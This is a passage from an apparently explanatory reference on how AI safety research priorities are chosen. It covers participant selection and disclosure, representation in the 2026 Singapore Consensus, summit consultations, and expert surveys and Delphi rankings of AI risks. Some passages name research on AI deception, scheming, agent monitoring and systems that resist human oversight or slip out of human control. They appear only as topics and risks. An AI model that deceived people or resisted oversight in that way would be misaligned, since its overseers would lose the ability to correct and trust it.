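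Candidates also had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but the resolution did not require the UN to publish them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found no individual declarations in the panel's first report. The report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture, but they observe that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some prominent members. Without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the panel's membership.

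In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. This is one outlet's investigation, and a tie to a donor does not prove influence. Published declarations of interest would have let readers judge the ties from the start.

### Political standing and technical depth

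A minister has more reason to read a report if her government's nominee worked on it, but nominees may water down findings that embarrass the governments that sent them. Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes this conflict in the negotiations over the UN panel. Developing countries, for which Oweke had been a negotiator, wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The final resolution gives government nominations only "due consideration".

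Pouget and colleagues argue that no single body can provide both political standing and technical depth. Including more governments slows the work and broadens its scope. But assessing research on advanced AI takes a specialised team that can work quickly, because important research often appears outside peer review and companies keep much of the newest data to themselves. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend two bodies. At the UN, governments would help write and approve a broad report over several years. Elsewhere, independent scientists would publish a narrower report on advanced AI every year. A finding that stalled in the political process could still appear in the technical report, which could also supply evidence to the UN.

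*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would combine the two functions in one organisation. A council of 40 states would approve a committee of 15 to 20 experts, none of whom currently works for industry or government, and could change the experts' report by a two-thirds vote. This would be simpler than coordinating two bodies, but a large enough group of governments could rewrite a finding it disliked. Another drawback is that the ban on industry employees would exclude the four members of the actual UN panel whom Oweke counts as employees of big US technology companies. Morse and colleagues would consult companies through a separate advisory council, because companies have the best information about new systems.

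The case for two bodies is stronger, but the existing pair doesn't match what Pouget and colleagues recommended. Experts write both reports, and governments don't approve the text of either. The memberships also overlap. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two other UN panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the 2026 report, and a third, Balaraman Ravindran, was India's nominee to its advisory panel in 2025.

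Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN's work. The two bodies therefore divide the subject matter, but they don't split the political and technical roles between them. A convener who cites both in support of a research agenda shouldn't count them as independent sources of support. Both also have weak political standing in the US, where many of the leading AI companies are based. The US government voted against the UN panel and is not on the 2026 report's list of nominating countries.

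### Sampling authors and drawing citizens by lot

A convener can avoid picking individuals by sampling from publication records. It might collect every paper on AI safety from three conferences over two years and choose authors at random. If it publishes the search terms, the list of papers and the method of the draw, an outsider can repeat the procedure.

The convener then uses judgement to define the field, since a search for "alignment" finds a different community from a search for "algorithmic harm". If the convener draws papers at random and invites their authors, someone with ten papers is up to ten times as likely to receive an invitation as someone with one. Records of peer-reviewed work also miss many company researchers and anyone who has never written a paper, such as a nurse who has watched a hospital's AI system fail.

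Randomly selected citizens are better suited to choosing between harms than to choosing research methods. The organiser chooses the population, the quotas and usually the experts who brief the participants, and invitations go out at random. Most of the remaining bias comes from who accepts.

If a fifth of the population follows AI closely and 10% of that group accept an invitation, while 2.5% of everyone else accept, that fifth will supply half of the volunteers. Quotas for age, sex and region would correct this only to the extent that interest in AI correlates with those characteristics. An organiser could ask about interest in AI on the recruitment form and set a quota for it.

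A simple lottery can leave a small minority without a seat. In an assembly of 100, a group that makes up 2% of the population would get two seats on average, but it would get none about 13% of the time. The organiser can reserve seats to prevent this, provided it says so. It should also publish how many invitations it sent and how many people in each group accepted, because the final membership can match every quota and still consist mainly of enthusiasts.

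### A minimum disclosure list

Whichever method a convener uses, it should publish at least the following:

- the selection rule as it stood before the invitations went out, with any later exceptions;
- the names of the selectors and their ties to the convener;
- everyone invited, and whether each person came through the convener, a nomination, a referral, an application or a draw;
- the number of people who declined or never replied, by type of organisation;
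- each participant's employer, research funders and financial stakes in AI companies;
- who paid for the process, how much they gave and on what conditions.

Refusals help explain why a group is underrepresented, though they are easy to leave out of the published record because they seem to concern people who had no part in the result. If a convener invites 40 company researchers and 40 people from civil society, and 35 of the researchers accept but only ten of the people from civil society do, the invitation list was balanced. The more likely problem is the cost of travel, the time required or distrust of the convener, and inviting more people may fix none of these.

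The European Commission already publishes biographies and declarations of interest for the experts on its scientific panel on AI, so the demand for declarations is realistic. But disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Tucker and colleagues also want the UN panel to have a standing committee on such conflicts, with rules for when a member must step aside.

### When publication puts people off

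Some people have good reasons to stay off a public list. A researcher may live under a government that distrusts foreign contacts, or work for a company that hasn't approved her involvement. A campaigner may expect harassment. If publishing names keeps such people away, the consultation becomes less representative and may lose the people with the most to say.

The UN and EU panels offer limited reassurance that disclosure requirements won't deter candidates. The UN received more than 2,600 applications despite asking candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest, but those candidates were not agreeing to make their interests public. The EU panel's experts did agree to publication. Both panels were prestigious, however, and people may be less willing to accept such terms from a little-known convener.

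The convener can easily take some precautions, such as explaining in the invitation what it will publish and reporting refusals as totals. It should merge very small categories, because "one academic from Iran" may be as revealing as a name. It could list someone at risk by region and type of organisation only, after an independent person has confirmed their identity. Tucker and colleagues describe a range of practices for declaring interests, from the European Medicines Agency's searchable public declarations to the UN climate panel's confidential disclosures, which a standing committee reviews. When checks are confidential, outsiders have to trust the checker, who should therefore not work for the convener.

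Pouget and colleagues drew on a workshop held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else attended. A consultation could keep remarks anonymous in the same way and still publish its list of participants, which would be enough for outsiders to check the selection.

The case for anonymity is weaker for people with more power over the result. Commenters can reasonably remain unnamed, but people who select the participants, write the draft or decide which comments to accept should be willing to do so under their own names. Anyone who cannot safely do that can still submit comments.

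## Who has to be represented

A convener can publish every detail of how it selected participants and still have invited the wrong people. An outsider can't judge whether it did without a view of who had a claim to take part.

### Three grounds for a seat

People can claim representation because the agenda affects them, because they know something relevant, or because nobody can carry out the agenda without them. Different people often qualify on each of these grounds. At a meeting in Delhi in February 2026, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that in some local languages the phrase for "waters have broken" literally means "thrown away water", so a medical AI system that translates word for word may miss an emergency (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026).

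Suppose a convener is deciding whether to make such failures a research priority. The decision affects the pregnant woman, who may never find out that the system misread her. A midwife who speaks the language knows what patients mean by the phrase and how often they use it, even if she never uses the system. The developer may employ nobody who speaks the language, but nobody can fix the model without its cooperation.

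The grounds for representation matter to different degrees in other topics. The 2026 Singapore list recommends screening commercial DNA orders to stop people from buying the ingredients of a biological weapon. A pandemic could affect anyone, so being affected doesn't single out any group. Virologists have a more specific claim because they know which sequences are dangerous, as do the companies that make DNA, because they would have to do the screening.

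Each ground also justifies a different kind of say. People affected by a harm should help decide how much it matters, and those with relevant knowledge should judge facts and methods, as in Kitcher's division of labour. The report *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, whose summary appears on a Social Science Research Council website, warns that AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash if affected people have no meaningful part. Being needed is a practical reason to be invited and has little to do with fairness. A company can become indispensable just by controlling access to its models, which is a poor reason to let it decide which of the models' harms researchers study.

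One person often qualifies on two grounds. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a paper on public consultations about AI, observes that the experts involved often work for the major suppliers of AI and have a direct interest in how governments regulate it. These experts supply both knowledge and the ability to act, so a convener may think its list is complete when nobody on it represents the people most exposed to AI risks. Experts in a 2026 Delphi study judged that those people are not the ones most responsible for the risks. A convener that writes down why it invited each person will notice if the most exposed have no representative.

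### Presence and influence

A group is present if one of its members takes part. It has influence if that member's contributions change the text, or if a passage is kept because that member defended it. Photographs and participant lists can establish presence, but the only evidence of influence is in drafts and comments.

If a convener keeps these records, an analyst can trace each comment into the next draft. She first splits the comments into separate requests, such as adding a topic or deleting a sentence, and notes what kind of organisation made each one. Two readers who don't know who made the requests then compare the drafts and mark each request as adopted, partly adopted or ignored. The analyst then compares the share of requests adopted from each kind of organisation.

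The share of a group's requests that the writers adopt can be a misleading measure of its influence. Suppose companies and civil society groups make 40 requests each. The writers adopt 12 from the companies, eight of which add or remove a whole topic, and 20 from civil society, 18 of which change only the wording. The companies did more to shape the agenda, even though civil society had more requests adopted. The analyst should therefore count changes of topic separately. She should also look separately at requests that only one group made, because when every group asked for a topic, it is hard to tell whose request got it included.

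Even a careful count would measure influence imperfectly. The writers might have planned a change before anyone requested it, people may not request changes they expect the writers to refuse, and conversations over lunch leave no record. Still, the count would show far more about influence than a participant list does, and the Singapore organisers could do one if they kept the comments.

Government consultations on AI raise the same problem. *Lost in Translation* compares what officials did with what citizens told them in three cases: a US request for comment on openly available models, Colombia's roadmap for ethical AI adoption, and an Australian discussion paper on responsible AI. It concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that policymakers "are not really listening" to citizens' concerns.

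### Who contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes its contributors as coming from AI developers, government safety institutes, academia and civil society. It gives no breakdown, so the figures below are this reference's own count of the printed list. The count covers the steering committee, writers, secretariat and other contributors, 120 people in all. Each person counts once, under the first affiliation listed. Public research institutes count with universities, except for a Chinese academy that counts as government because it belongs to a government ministry.

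| Sector | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit organisations and think tanks | 36 | 30% |
| Universities and research institutes | 34 | 28% |
| Governments and international bodies | 20 | 17% |
| Companies and industry bodies | 20 | 17% |
| Missing or unclear affiliation | 10 | 8% |

Each person is counted under the country where their organisation has its headquarters, whatever their nationality. On this rule, Singapore has 30 people, the US 29, China 22 and the UK seven. Canada, France and Switzerland have three each, India and South Korea two each, and Japan and the United Arab Emirates one each. Two more people work for international bodies, and 15 have no affiliation or one that is hard to place. Singapore, the US and China supply 81 of the 103 people with an identifiable country, or 79%. None of the 103 works for an organisation based in Africa or Latin America, although some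 of the 15 might. The organisers report 13 countries, two more than the 11 counted here, and the missing two are presumably among those 15.

Non-profits are the largest group, but they seem to represent a narrow part of civil society. The Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI, which both helped run the process, account for 11 of the 36, and most of the rest work for organisations that specialise in AI safety or AI governance. The contributor list includes no company that makes DNA and no trade union, consumer association, patients' group or child-protection charity, even though child safety and consumer protection are among the agenda's policy areas. The contributors knew a lot about AI, and several large developers that would have to act on the agenda took part, but hardly anyone there represented people who have a claim to be heard because of a particular harm.

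These figures count people by affiliation, which doesn't reveal their views. A researcher at a Singaporean university may also know more about rural India than an official in Delhi. A few people could reasonably go in a different sector, but this wouldn't change the overall pattern. The list doesn't show who spoke at the meeting or whose comments the writers used, and it counts a steering committee member the same as someone who sent in one remark.

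A Chinese-led project suggests how much the convener affects who takes part. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) with a long list of contributors. Most of the organisations listed are Chinese and none is a leading American AI developer, though the list includes people from Brazil, Sri Lanka and an Arab technology organisation. Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology contributed to both documents. The Chinese-led report proposes governance arrangements rather than research priorities, so the two projects would have attracted somewhat different people anyway. But both conveners called their results global while drawing heavily on their own countries.

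### The African critique

A narrow group of participants matters most if it leads to a narrow idea of harm. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) argues that this has happened. She works for the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, such as help someone build a weapon, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses it, on whom and under what institutions. Her examples of deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers, an automated welfare system with no right of appeal and a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested.

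According to Orembo, government safety institutes concentrate on model risks, and very few countries in the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) belong to their networks. A model can therefore pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still do harm elsewhere. Remedies may also work less well in some countries. Publishing a transparency report, for example, does much less where courts, regulators and journalists can't act on it. Orembo accepts that the risks of the most advanced models deserve serious attention, but she thinks other risks receive too little.

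The 2026 Singapore edition supports part of her case, mainly in what it emphasizes. Its executive summary gives priority to misuse, to models that anyone can download and to systems that resist human oversight, all of which start from what a model can do. But the agenda also calls for real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health and for tests that better predict how reliable AI agents are in actual use.

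Her examples also call for different remedies. Researchers can build a test for medical translation in a neglected language, so a technical agenda could include that problem if someone in the meeting raised it. The welfare system's missing right of appeal is mainly a matter of law and administration. Inviting more African participants would not get it onto the Singapore list unless the organisers first changed the scope, which excludes policy research.

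Researchers in the Global South have meanwhile begun to set their own priorities. On 20 February 2026, at India's AI Impact Summit, five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. They include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and ITS Rio in Brazil. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, announced five projects for the first year:

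- tests of how well AI models work in different languages;
- a classification of gender-related harms, to improve incident reporting;
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems;
- better evaluation methods, with a study of effects on jobs;
- an assessment of whether AI health tools help doctors.

Aneja argued for the network largely on the grounds that civil society organisations work close to where people use AI and can find risks that laboratory tests miss. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub gave the example of a farming tool that speaks in a man's voice, which might increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. This harm is conjectural, but a laboratory is unlikely to test for it unless someone suggests it.

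The network has selection problems of its own. Africa has over 2,000 documented languages and Masakhane works on only 50, according to figures from Chair reported by Digital Watch. Somebody will have to choose which languages get tests first, and speakers of the others could make the same complaint about the network that it makes about the safety institutes. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called the launch "timely but also late". Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned that several similar networks were starting at once and urged them to coordinate.

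Three months later, Aneja contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, so the concerns of the Global South had at least one well-informed advocate there. Without the drafts, outsiders can't tell whether the text changed because of her.

### Complaints about access to summits

Civil society groups have made similar complaints about the international AI summits, where governments discuss which risks deserve attention. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "participation paradox" in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but still largely exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions.

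A summit can grow several thousandfold without giving newcomers any more say. India's 2026 summit is the clearest example in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), which reports 600,000 recorded participants, compared with about 100 at the first summit in Bletchley in 2023. The Indian summit was open to the public, and the government set up working groups and accredited civil society events, but the organisers barred civil society on the day the Prime Minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. The paper also cites a complaint by Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

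The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew milder criticism. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions welcomed it as a start but found that women and Indigenous Peoples were insufficiently represented and that groups had few chances to talk directly with governments. They asked the UN to help participants from the Global South get visas and to tell speakers about panel changes at least two weeks ahead. Such arrangements can determine who takes part, since small organisations can't easily rebook flights.

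These accounts come from people who want more access, and organisers might describe events differently. But the accounts make specific factual claims that would be easy to dispute if wrong. The complaints also go beyond attendance. Hickok and colleagues want a standard procedure for receiving and combining contributions, which would make it possible to check what happened to each one.

### The Paris consultation

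Before the Paris summit of February 2025, five French and international organisations ran a consultation that may be the largest attempt so far to widen participation. It had one part for citizens and one for experts. The organisers included the civic platform Make.org, France's national digital council and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit.

The citizens' part asked everyone one question, "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" Between 16 September and 4 November 2024, 11,661 people took part online (*What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, 2024). They submitted 575 proposals (the results page gives 649) and cast 121,325 votes, about ten each. Participants could vote for a proposal, against it or neutrally.

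The organisers accepted 502 proposals and sorted them by vote. A proposal counted as popular if more than 60% of votes favoured it, and as controversial if fewer than 60% did and more than 15% opposed it. They then set aside borderline cases and grouped similar proposals, which produced 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones. The popular ideas included labels for AI-generated content, limits on AI's environmental impact and more money for research on bias. "Stop the use of AI" was controversial, as was using AI to simplify administrative paperwork.

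The Future Society ran the expert consultation, in which more than 200 people from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents discussed how to put recommendations into practice. In December 2024 the organisers presented the combined results to more than 100 leaders at the OECD in Paris. *Consultations ahead of the AI summit* lists five priorities, each with requests for specific action: global governance, shared safety standards, education, environmental sustainability and AI for public-interest problems.

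The organisers describe contributors "from around the globe", but their report on the citizens' part compares participants' age and gender with those of the French population. That comparison suits a national exercise but can't show whether the participants resembled the world's population. They were also volunteers, so the vote shares reflect the views of people who chose to spend time on an AI consultation.

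Some of the summit's results resemble what the organisers had requested. They had asked for a "GreenAI Leaderboard" to compare the sustainability of AI models, and the summit launched an AI Energy Score Leaderboard. They had also asked for an international task force on disruption to labour markets, and according to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, the summit announced a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

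The match is weaker for requests that would have put pressure on companies, such as a report card on their safety commitments and mandatory efficiency standards. Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues later wrote in *10 AI Governance Priorities* (2025) that the summit had only partly closed the gaps and that concrete, enforceable mechanisms were still missing. Most of the group worked for The Future Society, so they were judging the response to their own consultation.

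Even the close matches don't prove influence, because the French government may already have planned those initiatives. The organisers had promised to send the results to the summit's working groups. If the groups had published their plans before and after receiving the results, outsiders could have looked for changes. Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for the summit, made no commitment when she thanked participants for "calling us to action".

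### The case against wide inclusion

Some people who care about an agenda's legitimacy have reasons to keep the group small. Wide participation may turn a technical agenda into a list of general hopes, and it may take too long in a field that changes every few months. Worse, it may crowd out rare catastrophes, because people naturally speak about harms they have experienced. A hazard with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing ten million people causes as many deaths on average as one that kills 10,000 people every year. Relatives of people killed by the second hazard can come to a meeting, but the first has no bereaved relatives until the catastrophe has happened.

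The Paris consultation supports the first worry. Its popular ideas range from medical diagnosis to copyright, and few would help a laboratory choose its next project, partly because the question was about the public good rather than safety research. But broad questions put to large groups also tend to produce broad agreement. In vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*, an earlier online exercise with over 1,000 people, 307 of 389 statements (79%) reached firm consensus, and that much agreement does little to show which statements should take priority.

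The evidence on speed is more favourable to inclusion. The citizens' consultation in Paris took nine and a half weeks from opening to published report. The 2026 Singapore organisers took about two months just to go from meeting to publication. An online vote by thousands of people is quick, but long deliberation or negotiation between governments would take much longer.

The cases also don't show that wide participation crowds out attention to severe risks. Of the popular ideas in Paris, the one with the most proposals (34) was to monitor the growth of AI and define its role. It included keeping AI under human control to prevent "potential loss of control". This is modest evidence, because the organisers grouped the proposals about human control with others about protecting human contact, and the participants may have been thinking of everyday dependence on AI.

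After the summit, Jeanmaire and colleagues asked 44 civil society organisations to rank ten governance measures, with ten points for first place, nine for second and so on. Legally binding "red lines" against certain high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems came first with an average of 7.25 points. Plans for managing AI crises came third with 5.98, and sustainability, equity and labour protections came ninth with 3.57. This order suggests that civil society does not care only about familiar, everyday harms.

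The survey has weaknesses as a test because it was small, organisations chose whether to answer, and the top item combined uncontrollable AI with human rights, so respondents could support it for different reasons. It also measured the views of organisations, which may differ from those of the people they speak for. *Lost in Translation* cites a 2023 University of Toronto survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, in which respondents preferred that AI companies regulate AI themselves, a view that probably few of the 44 organisations share.

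Severe risks did become less of a priority in Paris, but the governments seem to have been responsible. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes lively side events on loss of human control while national leaders talked about speeding up AI. Many civil society organisations were extremely disappointed with the final declaration because it neglected those dangers. On this evidence, a convener worried about catastrophic risks has more reason to worry about a host with other priorities than about inviting a wider range of participants.

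A convener could still guard against crowding out by reserving part of its agenda for catastrophes that nobody has yet experienced and by leaving the choice of methods to specialists. Deciding how large that part should be means weighing present harms against possible future ones, so the people suffering the present harms have a strong claim to take part in the decision.

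## How separate opinions become a ranked list

The convener can combine participants' opinions into one ranked list by averaging their scores, or by running a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their ratings after seeing everyone else's. A facilitator can also look for a position that all the participants will accept. The Singapore Consensus was produced in a similar way, by revising a draft in response to comments.

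These methods treat disagreement differently. Suppose ten experts rate a topic from 1 to 5, and seven give it a 5 while three give it a 1, for a mean of 3.8. Another topic gets eight 4s and two 3s, which also average 3.8. The topics tie in a table of averages, even though three experts gave the first one the lowest possible rating. In a Delphi exercise, those three would see how the others had rated it and why, and could change their ratings or defend them. A facilitator would ask them what they disliked about the topic and try to rewrite it to meet their objections.

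### Scoring 105 research areas

In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Expert Survey*, presented as the first ranking of technical AI safety research by expert scores. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) used recent literature and advice from about 15 experts to divide the field into 105 areas, leaving out policy research. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published in those areas, and 53 responded. Each respondent chose the categories they knew and rated areas within them, which produced 546 assessments, or about five per area.

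Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that an additional targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's problems.

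O'Brien and colleagues averaged each set of ratings and multiplied the two means to get the area's "promise", which can reach 25. They multiplied the means because they thought an area should do well on both questions to deserve priority. The table lists the top five areas and three from further down.

| Rank | Research area | Mean importance (ratings) | Mean tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
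| 1 | Forecasting what larger models will be able to do | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
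| 44 | Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 45 | Building verifiable and robust AI systems | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| 76 | Theory of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Very few people's ratings put forecasting first. Only three experts rated its importance, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, its promise score would have been (13 ÷ 3) × 4.25 = 18.42. That is below the score of the area ranked fifth (19.13), and forecasting would have come sixth. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and ask readers to treat the results as directional, but people may still read more into a numbered list.

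They also singled out 15 "most promising" areas, which were supposed to average at least 4 on both questions. Two of the 15 fall short on tractability: safety in interactions between AI agents (3.86) and the study of how language models reason (3.50). Two lower-ranked areas that meet the threshold, on communication protocols and on aligning AI with diverse values, were left out. The slip is small, and readers can find it only because O'Brien and colleagues published the full table.

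Another 29 areas, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, have no rank because too few people rated them. Someone who saw only the ranking might conclude that experts think little of this research, when hardly any of them rated it. O'Brien and colleagues noticed the gaps during the survey and wrote to 45 more experts, but some gaps remained. They suggest that a panel heavy with machine-learning academics may have favoured topics popular in that field. Of the 43 respondents who described themselves, 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy or governance.

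Comparisons between areas are also unreliable because different people rated them. If specialists in AI agents are generous and specialists in chip security are strict, agent research will rank higher even if both groups see equal value in their fields. Many respondents were probably rating areas in which they publish, after reading that the results would guide funders. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal of optimism about the research, but people assessing their own work would also be likely to rate it highly. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody could check for this bias.

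Experts disagreed sharply about some areas, which the averages don't show. Twelve experts rated the importance of building verifiable and robust systems, and their ratings had a mean of 3.92 and a variance of 2.63. Seven 5s, two 4s, a 2 and two 1s would produce those figures. The 16 experts who rated the importance of detecting hidden capabilities in models agreed much more closely, with a variance of 0.38. O'Brien and colleagues list the areas with the most and least agreement in an appendix, but the variance doesn't affect an area's rank.

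Multiplying the means can make an area look more promising than any rater thought it was. If one expert thinks an area is vital but hopeless (5 and 1) and another thinks it is trivial but easy (1 and 5), each expert's own product is 5. But both means are 3, so the area scores 9, as if both experts had given it a 3 on each question. A convener could avoid this by multiplying each expert's two ratings first and then averaging the products.

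### What the definitions favour

The survey's definition of severe harm gives research on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control an advantage over research on harms that affect many people but do less damage to each. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects a million applicants may kill nobody, and a respondent might doubt that the cost reaches $10 billion. That respondent could think research on such tools is important in the ordinary sense and still disagree with the statement. The definition also treats all harms above its threshold alike. An accident that kills 200 people and a pandemic that kills millions both count as severe harm, so a respondent could give a 5 to research on either.

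The budget in the tractability question has a clearer effect. Controlling access to models to protect them from theft, for example by requiring several people to authorise access, ties for third in importance among the 76 ranked areas. It falls to 44th on promise because respondents doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues chose that sum because funders can act on it, and they list areas like this one separately as candidates for larger and longer programmes. A government with $500 million to spend over ten years would need to ask a different question and might get a very different ranking.

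The word "measurable" in the survey question may have favored research on testing, because testing produces measurements. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluation, detection or monitoring, while theories of deep learning rank near the bottom. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that experts prefer practical evaluation to theory. They may be right, but the wording could also explain part of the pattern. The survey used only one version of the question, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

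The two questions also assume different amounts of progress. Importance assumes a complete solution that people adopt, whereas tractability requires only significant progress. A method of proving that an AI system is safe might prevent great harm, but only once it is complete. It could therefore score high on both questions even if spending $10 million on it prevented no harm.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

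Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger exercise with 272 experts from 37 countries. It had three rounds:

1. In September 2025, the experts rated risks within their own expertise, from a list of 24. For each one they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once for business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk. They could also explain their ratings.
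2. In October, the researchers showed them how everyone had answered, with comments stripped of names, and invited revisions.
3. In November, the experts saw the October results and could revise again.

In total, 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds.

Under business as usual, five risks had the highest mean severity: dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Their means ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, too close for their order to matter much. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, led by dangerous capabilities at 21.5%. With pragmatic mitigation, the estimates for every risk fell, but five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment,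 and centralised power.

These probabilities depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. The scale put more than a million deaths on the same level as more than $100 billion in losses, or $100,000 per life. A convener that valued lives more highly would need a larger financial threshold, and some of the probabilities would probably fall. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

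The order was also different when all the experts answered a simpler question, choosing up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (27%), followed by centralised power (24%) and disinformation (22%). Overreliance on AI came eighth on this measure but 20th on severity. Experts chose their main worries from the whole list, whereas they rated severity only in areas they knew.

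Participants also judged who was exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They rated AI users and other affected people as the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.

Of the panelists who gave a region, 79% were from North America or Europe, while only two people were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. Of those who gave an employer, 45% worked for universities, 5% for governments and 4% for leading AI companies. Some experts nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more worried about AI than their peers. They also note that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

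The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Two bank employees are listed as authors, and many of the listed authors were also panellists. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence how the data were collected, analysed or reported, and that no author with a competing interest helped design the study or analyse its findings. They published the data, so outsiders can at least check the calculations.

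Delphi rounds can correct misunderstandings. An expert who had confused AI welfare with human welfare might notice the mistake when reading the comments and change her rating. People may also move towards the majority because they are tired of defending an unusual view. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, a study from health and exercise science, Speed and Metwally (2025) warn that Delphi panels can drift towards average or very general statements and sideline useful minority views. They add that whoever summarises the comments influences what the panel takes from them. For at least one risk, Saeri and colleagues put an AI-written summary above the experts' comments, though the experts could still open the comments. They also filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which saved time but made it easier to leave an answer unchanged.

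According to Saeri and colleagues, experts still disagreed, most of all about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. An average of 21.5% could come from a panel in which everyone says about 20%, or from one in which a fifth are nearly certain and the rest see almost no chance. Readers need the spread of answers to tell these apart. The paper's supplement also quotes three to five comments on each risk, but the researchers favoured views that several experts shared, so an objection raised by only one expert was unlikely to be quoted.

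### From a list of risks to a list of research

A funder can't turn the risk ranking directly into a research budget. Suppose one risk causes 100 units of expected harm and a research programme would reduce that harm by 1%. Another causes 20 units, and a programme costing the same would reduce it by 10%. Research on the smaller risk would prevent two units of harm, twice as much as research on the larger one. The funder therefore needs to know how far research would reduce each risk, what it would cost and how much others already spend on it. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about any of these, and they acknowledge that their study leaves tractability "untouched".

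The scenario with pragmatic mitigation is not a good substitute. In that scenario, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%, one of the largest drops. But the scenario did not specify any measures, so the experts might have had treaties, regulation or industry agreements in mind. Risks with higher starting probabilities could also fall by more.

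Some severe risks may need little laboratory research. Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards in AI models cannot resolve the structural causes of inequality and centralised power. They assign those problems to competition policy, labour protections and other governance arrangements. Other risks can share a line of research. Better ways of understanding a model's internal workings might reveal deception, hidden capabilities and security flaws, but no single entry in a list of risks would show the combined value of that research.

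A convener could follow Kitcher's division of labour by having a broad panel rate the harms and then asking specialists how much particular research programmes would reduce them with a given budget. Readers could then see whether a topic ranked low because the panel cared little about the harm or because the specialists saw no way to reduce it.

### When agreement counts as consensus

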